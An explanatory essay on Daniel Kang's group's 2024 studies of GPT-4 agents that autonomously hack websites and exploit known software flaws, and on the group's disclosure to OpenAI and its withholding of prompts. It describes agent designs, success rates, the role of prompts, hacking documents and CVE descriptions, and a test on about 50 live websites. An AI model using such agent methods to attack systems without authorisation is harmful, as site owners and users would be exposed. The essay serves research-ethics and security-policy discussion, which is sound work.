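# Daniel Kang on disclosing and publishing research into AI hacking capability

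## The hacking-agent studies and the disclosure rules they drew on

Daniel Kang is a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. In 2024 his group published three studies showing that software agents running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, could break into websites and exploit flaws in real programs on their own. The group told OpenAI about the first two studies before publishing them and withheld the agents' full instructions from the public, in the second study at OpenAI's request. Kang and his co-authors appealed to security researchers' customs for announcing dangerous findings, but those customs developed around flaws in particular pieces of software and fit a language model's general hacking skill less well.

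Kang came to security from data analysis. He took his doctorate at Stanford, did postdoctoral work at Berkeley, and worked on making machine-learning analytics usable by scientists and analysts, according to *Daniel Kang*, a profile by the research philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 changed his direction. He told Adams (2024), in *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*, that it was apparent the technology would "be a big deal for nonexperts". He joined Illinois in August 2023, and the first hacking paper followed six months later. He has continued to work on AI hacking, and AI companies and governments now use his CVE-Bench, which tests how well agents find and exploit real flaws, according to *Daniel Kang*, a profile by the AI safety research programme MATS.

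### The three studies

An LLM agent is a large language model connected to tools such as a browser or a terminal. A person writes the prompt, the instructions the model receives at the start of the run, and the model then acts without further guidance. It reads a page, chooses an action, and uses the result to choose the next one.

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, February 2024) tested such agents on websites that the researchers had built and isolated from the internet. The sites contained 15 vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that allow behaviour the software's makers never intended, which the researchers rated from easy to hard. For each one, they gave the agent a goal, such as stealing a user's private data, and ten minutes to reach it. The agent had a browser, a terminal, a tool for running code and six public documents on web hacking. The researchers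 did not tell it which kind of flaw to look for.

GPT-4 succeeded on 11 of the 15 flaws (73.3%) within five attempts, and in 42.7% of single runs. GPT-3.5, its predecessor, succeeded on one flaw. The group also tried eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. None succeeded on any flaw, and most could not use the tools properly. The best, OpenChat 3.5, attempted the right kind of attack about a quarter of the time but could not adapt to the website's responses. Fang and colleagues expected further tuning to close that gap.

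They also tested which parts of the set-up mattered. When they removed both the documents and the detailed prompt, GPT-4's success rate fell to 13%. So a good deal of the result depended on a few pages of text, which is relevant to what the group later withheld.

In April, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) moved from home-made test sites to real software in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. They tested an agent on 15 flaws in open-source programs, which they ran in a sandbox so that no users were at risk. Fourteen of the flaws came from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, whose entries are called CVEs. The other came from an academic paper on a database attack, a form of which thieves had used to steal $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. The researchers call a vulnerability "one-day" when it is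 public but the operator of a given system has not yet patched it. They gave the agent the CVE description and asked for a working exploit, a way of taking advantage of the flaw.

The headline figure of 86.7% is a "pass at 5" score, the share of tasks on which at least one of five attempts succeeds. GPT-4 made five attempts at each of 15 flaws, for a total of 75 runs. It succeeded in 30 runs (40%) and failed in 45, but the successes covered 13 of the 15 flaws, or 86.7%.

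Some gap between the success rate per attempt and the success rate over five attempts is expected from arithmetic alone. If every flaw were equally hard and each attempt had an independent 40% chance, the chance of at least one success in five would be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The real score is a little lower because successes cluster on the easier flaws. February's results show much stronger clustering: 42.7% per run would give about 94% on the same assumptions, but the group observed 73.3%. GPT-4 exploited two of those flaws on all five attempts and failed every time on four others.

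The group preferred pass at 5 because an attacker needs to get in only once. That is fair if retrying is cheap and nobody notices the failures. The group estimated that an average run cost $3.52, so at a 40% success rate each working exploit cost $8.80, compared with roughly $25 for half an hour of a human expert's time. Their experiment did not estimate the consequences of being noticed.

Without the CVE description, GPT-4's pass at 5 dropped to 7%, or one of the 15 flaws. It identified the right vulnerability in a third of the cases but mostly failed to exploit it. GPT-3.5, the same eight open-weight models and two widely used vulnerability scanners all scored zero even on the easier version of the task, although the scanners do not handle several of the flaws. Eleven of the flaws had become public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of those, so it was not simply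 reproducing write-ups from its training data, though it could search the web.

The third paper, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, June 2024), aimed to improve on the 7%. The April agent tended to pick one type of attack and stick with it, so the new system divided the work. A planning agent explored the website, a manager decided which specialists to send in, and each specialist tried one family of attacks and reported back. None of them received a description of the flaw.

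The study's figures differ between versions. In the first, Fang and colleagues reported 15 vulnerabilities, a pass at 5 of 53% and a success rate of 33.3% per run. That version was inconsistent, since its tables list 14 vulnerabilities and its cost estimate assumes that 18% of runs succeed. The revised version reports 14 vulnerabilities, a pass at 5 of 42% and a success rate of 18% per run, and its figures are the better ones to cite. The ACL Anthology's *Daniel Kang* page shows that the work has since appeared in the proceedings of a European computational linguistics conference, with Yuxuan Zhu as first author.

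Security people usually use "zero-day" to mean a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, who have therefore had zero days to do so. In their title, Fang and colleagues meant a flaw unknown to whoever is running the system, and in practice one that nobody had described to the agent. Every flaw on their list already had a CVE entry, dated between February and May 2024. The flaws were new to GPT-4 because its training data stopped in December 2023. So the study shows agents rediscovering published flaws without a description, which is clearly harder than the April task. It does not show that they could find flaws nobody knew about, though in one run an agent did exploit a weakness other than the catalogued one.

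All of this is now dated. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December 2026, two OpenAI models running with their safeguards off had broken through the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The network had no deliberately planted way in.

### How disclosure works for ordinary software

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in, for example, a phone's operating system tells the maker privately, allows time for a patch and then publishes. Publishing immediately would inform attackers as well as the people who could fix the flaw. Many people, including Kang's group, call this practice responsible disclosure. Happe and Cito (2025) explain in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* that the industry now prefers "coordinated" because the older name implied that anyone who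 did otherwise was irresponsible.

Some researchers practiced full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw without first giving the maker time to fix it. Happe and Cito trace the practice to the early 2000s, when software companies often failed to act on reports or threatened to sue the people who sent them. Researchers treated this way had reason to think that only publicity would get a flaw fixed.

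Deadlines came out of this as a compromise. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, explained that its policy followed more than a decade in which Google's researchers let vendors decide when a flaw should become public. Many fixes took over six months, and some never arrived. There was also growing evidence that attackers were independently finding many of the same flaws, so it wasn't safe to keep a flaw quiet while waiting for a fix.

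Google Project Zero gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker releases a patch in that time, the team publishes the technical details 30 days later, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise it publishes them on day 90, or up to 14 days later if the maker commits to shipping a fix by then. The limit is seven days for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. The Zero Day Initiative, which also passes researchers' findings to makers, allows 120 days. Project Zero calculated that, as of July 2025, makers had fixed 95.5% of the flaws it had reported under a 90-day deadline before the deadline passed.

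The rule is still in force. Willis (2025) announced one addition on a trial basis. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero now tells the public which company received the report, which product it concerns, and when the 90 days end. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The technical details stay private in the meantime.

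Project Zero argues for publishing a flaw's details once a patch exists because attackers take patches apart to see what changed and soon work out the flaw for themselves. Defenders rarely have time for that, so secrecy at this stage mostly keeps information from them. But publication also starts a race between attackers and everyone who has not yet installed the patch. The April study measured that race. The CVE description that raised GPT-4's success rate from 7% to 86.7% is a normal product of disclosure working as intended.

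### Why a model's ability to hack is harder to report

The ordinary disclosure rules do cover one episode in the February paper, because it involved a particular flaw and a particular person who could have repaired it. Besides the sandboxed sites, Fang and colleagues tested their agent on about 50 real websites, chosen because they looked old and neglected, and it found a flaw in one of them. The site held no personal information. The researchers tried to report the flaw to the site's owner but could not find any contact details, and they kept the site's name out of the paper. Happe and Cito later asked how the group had got approval to test the real sites.

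The main finding of the three studies was that GPT-4 could hack, and this ability could not be repaired the way a software flaw can. A software flaw is in a known piece of code, and once the maker changes that code, anybody can check whether the attack still works. The ability that Kang's group measured came from the model together with its tools, the documents and the prompt, and it covered many kinds of attack. OpenAI could train the model to refuse, or watch for suspicious use and close accounts, but neither is a patch. In February the group found that OpenAI's public interface did not block the hacking at all. They added that if it did, people could use known jailbreaks, which get a model to do what its maker has trained it to refuse. A blanket refusal would also hinder penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems.

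Under coordinated disclosure, researchers keep technical details secret for a limited time and then release them. The first 90 days are for finishing a patch, and the next 30 are for installing it. This timetable doesn't make sense when there is no patch to wait for. If a researcher withholds a prompt because the model can still hack, it is hard to say what would end the secrecy. Hardware has posed a milder version of the problem. Google let its deadline run to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, a set of flaws in computer processors, but the companies involved had specific fixes to prepare.

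Happe and Cito distinguish between disclosing a finding and disclosing a tool. A finding is a flaw in somebody's system, and they want researchers to report it privately in the usual way. They see an LLM agent as more like the general-purpose attack programs that security firms routinely release as open source, since it is not an exploit for any one flaw. Another research team had withheld its code, saying that disclosure was still under way. Happe and Cito wondered who the team could be disclosing to, since it had tested only on an artificial network. The question also applies to sandbox studies in general.

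Kang's group could report its findings to OpenAI, but OpenAI did not own the software that its model could break into, and Project Zero sends its reports to whoever has to develop the fix. The makers of the programs in the April and June studies mostly knew about the flaws already, since the CVE entries were public. The people exposed were those running copies they had not yet updated, and a private message to OpenAI did not reach them. Such a message also would not have prevented misuse of open-weight models, if any had been good enough, because no provider can watch or block what people do with a model they have downloaded.

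## What the group told OpenAI and what it withheld

OpenAI is the only company that Kang's group reported telling about its hacking agents. The available information about their contact comes from a few sentences in the group's papers, one public reply from OpenAI, and remarks Kang made to journalists.

### Notice and withholding, paper by paper

The group's terms differed from one paper to the next.

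| Paper | Notice to OpenAI | What the group withheld | Reason given | Who could still get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites, February 2024 | Before publication | Full prompt, names of the six hacking documents, detailed steps | The group's own decision | Researchers, on request |
| One-day flaws, April 2024 | Before publication | Prompts | The group's own decision and OpenAI's request | People who asked the group |
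| Teams of agents, June 2024 | Not mentioned | Prompts and code do not appear | None | No offer |

In February, Fang and colleagues presented withholding details as their own choice. They wrote that they had told OpenAI before publication, but did not report any reply or request from the company. Researchers could ask for the missing details, though the group did not explain how it would decide who counted as a researcher.

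By April, according to Fang and colleagues, OpenAI had "explicitly requested" that they not release the prompts to the broader public. They would still supply the prompts on request, and this time they did not limit the offer to researchers. OpenAI's request may not have changed much, since elsewhere in the same paper they gave "ethical reasons" for leaving the prompt out, as they had two months earlier.

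The first version of the paper on teams of agents, published in June 2024, has no ethics statement. Fang and colleagues left out the prompts and code without giving a reason, and did not offer access to them. Readers could not tell from the paper whether OpenAI had heard about the work before publication.

The group did not say when it contacted OpenAI about the February or April results. One of the 15 flaws in the April paper became public on 18 March 2024, and the paper is dated 11 April, so OpenAI could hardly have had the complete results for more than 24 days, though it may have seen partial results sooner. Twenty-four days is much shorter than Project Zero's 90 days, and leaves little time to work out a response to a new kind of misuse.

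OpenAI replied publicly in February, when The Register, a technology news site, asked it about the website study. A spokesperson said, "We thank the researchers for sharing their work with us," and added that the company did not want people to use its tools for malicious purposes and was always working to make its systems more robust against such abuse. OpenAI did not dispute the results or announce any specific change. It had earlier described GPT-4's help with cyberattacks as limited and incremental. When Adams wrote about the research for the university in May, after the second paper, he quoted the February reply and no newer one.

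The reply supports the group's claim that it had shared the February work. The group is the only source for OpenAI's later request about the April prompts.

Kang also told The Register that OpenAI had been generous in not banning his account. By contrast, he said, the image-generation company Midjourney had banned researchers and journalists for pointing out apparent copyright problems. He wanted AI companies to offer safe harbour, a guarantee that they will not punish researchers for this kind of testing, along with agreements on responsible disclosure. Without such a guarantee, OpenAI could have cut off the group's access to the model, which gave the company some leverage over what the group published. Kang did not suggest that OpenAI had used that leverage.

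### How much the secrecy removed

The group published most of the design. For the April agent, Fang and colleagues named the model, the agent framework and the kinds of tool it used. They listed the CVE number of every catalogued flaw and the average number of steps the agent took on each. The code came to 91 lines, including debugging and logging statements, and the prompt was 1,056 tokens long, or probably about 800 words. They also described the prompt in general terms, saying that it encouraged creativity and persistence.

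The group was similarly open about its agents' structure in the other two papers. The February agent's basic abilities could be implemented in as few as 85 lines of code, and the group built it from widely available parts, including OpenAI's service for making assistants. In the teams paper, Fang and colleagues explained which specialist agents they had created, how they had adapted one prompt template for each, and how the agents divided the work.

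An attacker who read all this would still have lacked the exact prompts and the list of documents. The best evidence of how much those mattered is February's ablation experiment, in which the group removed parts of the agent's set-up. With both the documents and the detailed prompt removed, the agent exploited about two of the 15 flaws instead of 11. Removing only the documents reduced its success more than removing only the detailed prompt, but either change left it unable to exploit any of the hard flaws.

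The group also thought that prompts made a large difference. In April, Fang and colleagues noted that another team's hacking agent seemed to perform much worse than theirs. They guessed that the prompt was largely responsible, but the gap was hard to explain because the other team had not released the details of its agent.

Even so, the ablation probably overstates how much the secrecy hindered an attacker. It compared the group's material with almost nothing, but an attacker could write another prompt and find other documents. Fang and colleagues had used public documents without modifying them. They withheld the titles but listed the topics, so anyone with some knowledge of web security could have put together a similar set.

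A better test would have given the published papers to people outside the group and measured how long they took to build an agent that worked as well. The group did not run this test, so we don't know how much protection withholding the text provided. Based on the ablation, I think it would have slowed down an unskilled person who wanted a finished tool, but would have been a much smaller obstacle to an experienced attacker, who also learned from the papers that the approach worked and which model to use.

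### The test on real websites

In February the group also withheld the name of the one website in which its agent had found a flaw during the test on about 50 live sites. The flaw was of a common type that lets an attacker plant a script in a web page. To choose the sites, Fang and colleagues excluded those that were static or built from secured templates, because these are rarely vulnerable, and then looked for older ones.

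The group wrote that it would keep the site's identity private until it could disclose the flaw to the site's creator. It found no contact details, which was predictable given how it chose the sites. An unmaintained site is more likely to have a flaw and less likely to have anyone to receive a report. If the group can't reach anyone, the secrecy has no obvious end and the flaw stays unfixed.

The researchers did not mention asking any of the site owners for permission, which penetration testers normally obtain first. They also did not say whether the agent stopped when it detected a weakness on a live site or went on to try using it, or what it did on the sites where it found nothing. They reported no concrete harm from the flaw they found, but that covers only one of about 50 sites.

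In their impact statement, Fang and colleagues wrote that they had tested the agents on sandboxed websites to make sure the work did not affect real systems or break laws. They did not mention the test on live sites, though they had reported its result in the paper's abstract. Kang also told The Register that the tests took place in a sandbox, and the publication reported that the group had not let its agents loose on the world. That is accurate for the 15 flaws behind the headline figures, but it does not fit the live-site test described in the paper.

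For the flaws in the April and June studies, the group reported testing only sandboxed copies of the software.

### What the group released later

The group continued to withhold its agents in October 2024. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) tested whether voice agents could carry out the practical steps of telephone fraud. They used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and a person played a gullible victim. The agents succeeded in 36% of attempts on real services, including Bank of America's website, and the researchers confirmed that money had moved. They did not test whether an agent could persuade a suspicious person.

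Fang and colleagues kept these agents private, partly so that companies such as OpenAI could build defences. They did not mention telling OpenAI about the work, and they did not offer access to other researchers. OpenAI could read the paper, but it is unclear whether it ever received the code or the prompts, which would have helped it test a defence. The prompts averaged 232 tokens, less than a quarter of the length of April's.

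The group released much more in 2025. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) published the data and code for *CVE-Bench*, a set of 40 tasks, each based on a critical flaw in an open-source web application. Every task includes a working copy of the vulnerable program and a grader that checks whether an attack has succeeded. The US AI Safety Institute contributed to the project. Ecosyste.ms lists *CVE-Bench* under an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, change and redistribute the material.

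Releasing the benchmark differs from publishing one of the 2024 agents because the benchmark supplies targets and a way to score attacks on them, and the user has to bring a capable model. The flaws in those targets were already public. Zhu and colleagues did not report notifying OpenAI or any other model maker before the release.

The group held back most of the reference exploits, the worked solutions it had made to confirm that each flaw was real. Setting up a program and reproducing its exploit had taken between 5 and 24 hours of work per flaw. UIUC Kang Lab's *CVE-Bench* page offers the solutions on request. The group posted one as an example in July 2025 and does not plan to publish them all. The group says this is to prevent data contamination. If the solutions were online, they could end up in a model's training data, and the model would then score well without having the skill. The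 page does not mention misuse.

Outsiders have since used the group's public benchmark, including OpenAI, which in 2024 had asked Kang's group not to release its prompts to the public. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a study of agents that improve their own methods, cites a score of 90% on the original version of the benchmark. The score comes from OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a company report on the model's abilities and risks. *CyberEvolver* used a later version because auditing had found problems in how the original judged success.

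The 2024 prompts do not appear in these later releases. Zhu and colleagues ran the June 2024 team system on the benchmark with one extra tool. They printed, in an appendix on prompts, the wording they had changed or added for two agents developed by others, but described only the structure of their own team system. They wrote that their code was available, but the public repository seems not to include the team agents as a separate package. A June 2025 listing of its files on uithub, a site that displays the contents of code repositories, has general files for an agent and its prompts but no folder for the teams.

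The repository does include a template that generates the assignment for each task. In the examples Zhu and colleagues printed, the assignment lists the permitted goals and forbidden attacks, and the easier version adds the public description of the flaw. A user can give the assignment to any agent.

The benchmark results are also some evidence of how useful the withheld prompts still were in 2025. Zhu and colleagues compared three agents, all running on GPT-4o. AutoGPT, a general-purpose open-source agent, had the highest success rate over five attempts, ahead of the group's team system, whose prompts the group had kept private. AutoGPT's default instructions were public, and the group had printed its own additions to them. The comparison is loose because AutoGPT owed some of its success to finding easier flaws than the intended ones, and all three agents failed on most of the tasks.

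## Kang's reasons for publishing results and holding back prompts

Kang and his co-authors' reasons are scattered across the ethics statements in the hacking papers, a few interviews, and a proposal on protecting AI researchers that Kang signed in March 2024. Several of these reasons support publishing the results but have no bearing on whether to hold back the prompts. The group borrowed others from software security, where they work better.

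### Reasons for publishing

In February, Fang and colleagues acknowledged that criminals could use their results, but said it was important to investigate what LLM agents might be able to do as the agents became more accessible. In April, they added that this work should happen in an academic setting. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-4, an agent took fewer than 100 lines of code, and a criminal who built one would be unlikely to announce it. The group also expected open-weight models to catch up, after which no provider could intervene. These are reasons to run the experiments, but publishing the results needs a further argument, because the group could have sent them only to AI companies and governments.

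The February paper cited the precedent of ethical hackers, who commonly study flaws and publish what they find. That custom makes sense because publication pushes the maker to fix a particular flaw and warns users to protect themselves. Nobody could fix GPT-4's hacking ability in the same way, so the custom doesn't settle whether announcing it was a good idea.

Kang made a better argument in IT Brew's *Teams of GPT-4 agents prove adept at autonomously exploiting zero days* (2024), which was that AI companies were relying on poor evidence when they decided what to release. He said the leading labs tested their models before release and reported that the models were no better than automatic scanners at finding vulnerabilities. Kang thought this was wrong, and that testing a model only as a chatbot would miss the problem. A chatbot cannot see the website and depends on a person's incomplete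 description of it, whereas an agent with a browser can see it directly. If he was right, any lab that tested only chatbots would miss the same problem, and a private message to OpenAI would not have corrected the others.

Companies can use such evidence well only if it is accurate, and the group sometimes overstated its case. Fang and colleagues ended the February paper by calling their results the "first examples of concrete harm from frontier models". But they reported no concrete harm from the one flaw they found on a live site, and they did the rest of the work in a sandbox.

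Kang later criticised the third study himself. In an April 2025 talk on CVE-Bench, the benchmark that Zhu and colleagues had built, he said he was "picking on my own lab". He said the team of agents had exploited up to 60% of its original test flaws, though the two versions of the paper report 53% and 42%. On CVE-Bench, the agents succeeded about 10% of the time without a description of the flaw. Kang took the gap as a sign that the first set of flaws was not representative, although the group had also changed the underlying model. An outside team with the withheld prompts could have tested the agents on other flaws in 2024.

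Kang also hoped to inform government. By May 2024 he had spoken to "some policymakers and congressional staffers", he told Adams, and he said that NIST, the US standards agency, was thinking about the issue too. He did not say that any of them had asked for the research, so their interest may have been a result of publication more than a reason for it. It was still a benefit of publishing, and a congressional staffer can cite a public paper without needing the prompt.

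The last reason was that GPT-4 added little to what attackers could already do. In Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories*, Kang said that "at the moment" it did nothing an expert human couldn't, and he advised organisations to follow security best practices. If an agent can only do what experts can, existing defences should work against it, and skilled attackers gain little from the announcement.

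This doesn't fit well with the group's own papers, which attribute the danger to low cost and scale. In February, Fang and colleagues predicted that automation would make attacks much cheaper and therefore more common. In the revised version of the team's paper, Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues put the cost of a successful exploit at $24.40, against $75 for a human expert. They expected an agent of similar ability to become three to six times cheaper within one to two years, which would bring the cost down to between $4 and $8. An attacker running many copies of an agent could also target more sites at once than the few an expert can handle.

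Best practice also takes time. Adams cites press reporting that some IT teams need as long as a month to patch a critical flaw after learning of it. Kang told Dark Reading that he was not sure the group's case studies would "help inform how to stop threats", so in his view publishing may have given people little more than a warning.

The comparison with experts is also dated. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026, found and exploited zero-day flaws in every major operating system and web browser. These were zero-days in the usual sense, so installing patches quickly would not have helped until somebody wrote them. Human experts find such flaws too, but Anthropic counted thousands of serious ones, according to *Managing Mythos*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis.

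### Reasons for withholding

Fang and colleagues wrote in February that the downsides of a full public release outweighed the benefits, but they did not list either. The best argument for their judgement is that most readers needed to know only that agents could hack websites, which they could learn from the published results. The exact prompt was mainly useful to someone who wanted to run the agent. Withholding is also easier to reverse, since the group could release a prompt later but could not retract one already released.

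The main drawback of holding back the prompts was that other researchers could not easily check or build on the work. The group had run into this problem itself when it could not explain why another team's agent did worse than its own. It reduced the problem by giving the prompts to people who asked, but this meant the group decided who could check its results.

In the February paper, Fang and colleagues also cited customary practice in security research. They wrote that researchers commonly describe an attack in general terms and leave out the code and detailed instructions so that people can put mitigations in place. But teams such as Google Project Zero also customarily publish the details once a patch is out. Fang and colleagues did not name a mitigation they were waiting for or a date when they would reconsider.

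In April the group also cited OpenAI's request as a reason for withholding its prompts. OpenAI could see how its customers used GPT-4, so it may have known things about misuse that the group did not. It also had a commercial interest in keeping instructions for hacking with its product private. The group did not report OpenAI's reasons, so outsiders can't tell how much weight the request deserved.

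Fang and colleagues added that many papers on advanced models and on security omit details for ethical reasons, and gave the 2020 paper on GPT-3, GPT-4's predecessor, as an example. The precedent is a loose one. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let people use it through an interface, where it could watch for abuse and close accounts. Kang's group had no such control over a prompt once it had sent out a copy. GPT-3 was also OpenAI's own product, so the example is little guide to what independent researchers should do.

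The revised teams paper adds an ethics statement, which the first version lacked. The group reports there that it disclosed the findings through OpenAI's responsible disclosure programme, and that it withheld its code and prompts because OpenAI had asked it to keep its agents confidential. This goes further than the April request, which covered only the prompts and did not rule out giving them to people who asked. The revised paper does not offer to share the prompts on request.

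It also describes withholding as best practice in cybersecurity, citing a vulnerability disclosure guide from OWASP, a software security non-profit. But such guides are written for flaws that somebody can fix.

### The safe-harbour proposal

A month after the first hacking paper, Kang and 22 co-authors published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). Red teaming here means probing a released model for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. *A Safe Harbor* asked AI companies to protect people who test their models in good faith, and its rules included a time limit. Kang later discussed the proposal in an interview for Robust Intelligence's *LLM Security and Abuse Cases*.

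Under the proposal's legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy, and it is not the sole judge of who acted in good faith. Under the technical safe harbour, it makes reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts and offers an appeal if it suspends one. It also promises not to limit research on the grounds that the findings might hurt its business. With these promises, Kang's group could have refused OpenAI's request with less fear of losing access to GPT-4.

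In return, researchers promise to report vulnerabilities promptly and to keep the details confidential for an agreed period, "usually 90 days". A 90-day period starting on 11 April 2024, the date of the one-day paper, would have ended on 10 July. The group had told OpenAI before 11 April, so the actual deadline would have been earlier. Kang would then have been free to publish the prompts, though not obliged to, and some decision at that point would have given readers the end date that the papers lack.

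Longpre and colleagues also describe how too much caution can do harm. They report, from informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues, that researchers who are unsure of the rules sometimes share findings only with close contacts. The work then becomes harder to reproduce, and the public learns about problems late. Longpre and colleagues found no settled view on when to notify a company or whether to release prompts. Kang's group therefore made its choice in February without an established rule for AI models, although Fang and colleagues presented it as ordinary security practice.

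OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its existing safe harbour to cover "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. An AI company can promise not to take action over the use of its own model, but it cannot give permission on behalf of anybody else. A safe harbour therefore could not have covered the group's test on about 50 live websites, which belonged to other people.

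### Public CVE notices and private prompts

Kang's secrecy about prompts seems to conflict with what he said about software flaws. After the April paper, Maruccia reported in *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself* that Kang had raised the idea of security organisations publishing less detail about vulnerabilities, so that GPT-4 would lack the descriptions it relied on. But Kang doubted that "security through obscurity" (a defence that depends on attackers not knowing something) would work, and preferred measures such as regular updates. Kang's exact wording is uncertain, because Maruccia was paraphrasing and called the one-day flaws zero-days, but the view matches the advice Kang gave Dark Reading.

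Removing the CVE description reduced the April agent's performance at least as much as removing the hacking documents and the detailed prompt reduced the February agent's, though the comparison is rough because the flaws were different. It is therefore hard to justify publishing one kind of text and withholding the other solely by how much each helps an attacker.

The better justification is that people running a vulnerable program need the notices to learn that the flaw exists, which versions it affects and whether to switch something off until they can update. Nobody has a list of them all, so the warning has to be public. Withholding the warning would not keep attackers out for long either, because they can study the patch to find the flaw.

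An operator can install an update without seeing an attack prompt. Fewer people have a legitimate use for one, mainly penetration testers, researchers and companies building defences, and Kang's group could send it to them individually. I think that difference reconciles Kang's two positions for the first two papers, where people could ask for the prompts.

The third paper is harder to defend on these grounds. Kang told IT Brew that nothing prevented attackers from using the same method already, which is the usual objection to security through obscurity. He also said defenders could use it for cheap penetration testing. But the group offered no access to the team agents, so a defender would have had to rebuild them, just as an attacker would.

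### Two tiers of model access

Kang also suggested to Adams that AI companies offer the public a limited model that could not do the harmful tasks his group had demonstrated. Authorised developers would get a second version, "a bit more uncensored" but with tighter control over who could use it. Limiting the public model addresses the problem more directly than withholding a prompt, because an attacker who writes a good prompt still needs a model that will carry it out. The second version would spare penetration testers from a blanket refusal.

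Jailbreaks and open-weight models would still offer ways around it, and someone has to decide who counts as authorised.

In 2026 the leading labs adopted arrangements of this general kind. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing alongside Claude Mythos Preview and limited the model to a few major technology companies, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing by the policy think tank IAPS. WashU's account also includes financial companies. Anthropic said the aim was to use the model's abilities for defence. The arrangement was stricter than Kang's idea, since Anthropic withheld the whole model from the public instead of only removing some of its abilities.

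OpenAI's approach was closer to Kang's. In June it released an improved GPT-5.5-Cyber to "trusted defenders". The model is for finding flaws and helping to patch them (The Hacker News, 2026).

Deciding who gets access has proved awkward. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported in 2026 that the National Security Agency had access to Mythos Preview but that CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian networks, did not. The White House was still negotiating with Anthropic. Longpre and colleagues had warned in 2024 that AI companies' access programmes tend to favour people with connections to the companies, and proposed that universities or other independent bodies approve researchers instead.

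## Whether this way of publishing helps or harms security

Chris Rohlf, a security researcher and former penetration tester, reviewed the group's first two papers on his website in February and April 2024. He argued that releasing the prompts would not have endangered anyone, and that without them outsiders couldn't check what the agents had done.

### Rohlf's case for releasing the prompts

Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, pointed out that the attacks in the February paper were old. Security testers already had programs such as sqlmap and Burp, which find and exploit the same kinds of flaw, largely by trying many inputs until one works. Fang and colleagues did not report comparing GPT-4 with these tools, so readers could not tell whether it gave an attacker any advantage.

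Rohlf was also unimpressed that the agent found only one flaw in its test on live websites. He said the flaw was not exploitable, which goes further than Fang and colleagues, who wrote only that the site held no personal information.

He therefore found the secrecy strange. He wrote that the security community generally discusses such attacks openly so that people can build defences, and that more detail about the prompts and test sites "would be unlikely to put anyone at risk". In April he added that defenders should assume attackers already have tools like these, in which case secrecy mostly keeps information from defenders.

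These arguments are in tension. Defenders lost little by not having the agent if existing tools worked as well. If it was a real advance, both defenders and unskilled attackers could have used it. The group's ablation suggests that the prompt and documents mattered, at least for GPT-4. The assumption that attackers already have equivalent tools is more plausible for well-funded groups than for amateurs, who had the most to gain from a finished prompt.

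The April paper tests two vulnerability scanners, but this only partly resolves the complaint about comparisons because the scanners do not handle several of the flaws. A fairer test would have compared the agent with a specialist tool on the kind of flaw that tool was built for.

### Did the agent devise its exploits or copy them?

Rohlf's April review, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, raised a more serious problem. He found public exploits for 11 of the 15 flaws, and the agent could search the web, so it might have found one of them and adapted it. Rohlf also tried to get a working exploit from a CVE description alone, and failed.

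Fang and colleagues reported that their GPT-4 agent exploited nine flaws newer than the model's training data. The model could not have memorised exploits for these flaws, but the agent may have found some online during the test.

Copying probably doesn't explain every success. The agent exploited 13 flaws, including at least two for which Rohlf had found no public exploit. He may have missed some exploits, or the agent may have worked from a detailed technical write-up. His own failed attempt is weak evidence because he didn't have the group's prompt.

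The group published neither the agent's logs nor its prompt, although it offered the prompt on request. The logs could have settled the matter by showing which pages the agent opened and what it took from them. With the prompt, an outsider could have repeated the test with web search switched off. The group had itself run into this problem when another team did not release its agent.

What defenders should expect depends on whether an agent can write its own exploits. An agent that only finds and runs public exploits is still dangerous because it saves an unskilled attacker a lot of work, but it can only attack flaws for which somebody has already written an exploit. An agent that can write its own threatens every unpatched system from the day a flaw becomes public.

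Some later work has been published more openly. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan tested two agents on a flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript code. No public exploit existed, so the agents had to develop their own by reading the source code, debugging, and trial and error. They solved most of the challenges in under an hour. Heelan released the code, the raw data and a detailed write-up, so readers can check how the agents did it.

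Rohlf assumed the group had acted in good faith, but he also thought that publishing such research without the data "reinforces the false narrative that AI models are dangerous for cyber security" and need controls. He expected AI to give defenders a significant advantage. He was right that the group's claims were hard to check, but they could still have been true.

### What other hacking researchers released

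Most researchers in the field published more than Kang's group did. Happe and Cito reviewed 16 papers on 15 systems that use language models for hacking. They used the references in ten survey papers to trace the field back to two early systems, then added later papers that cited either one.

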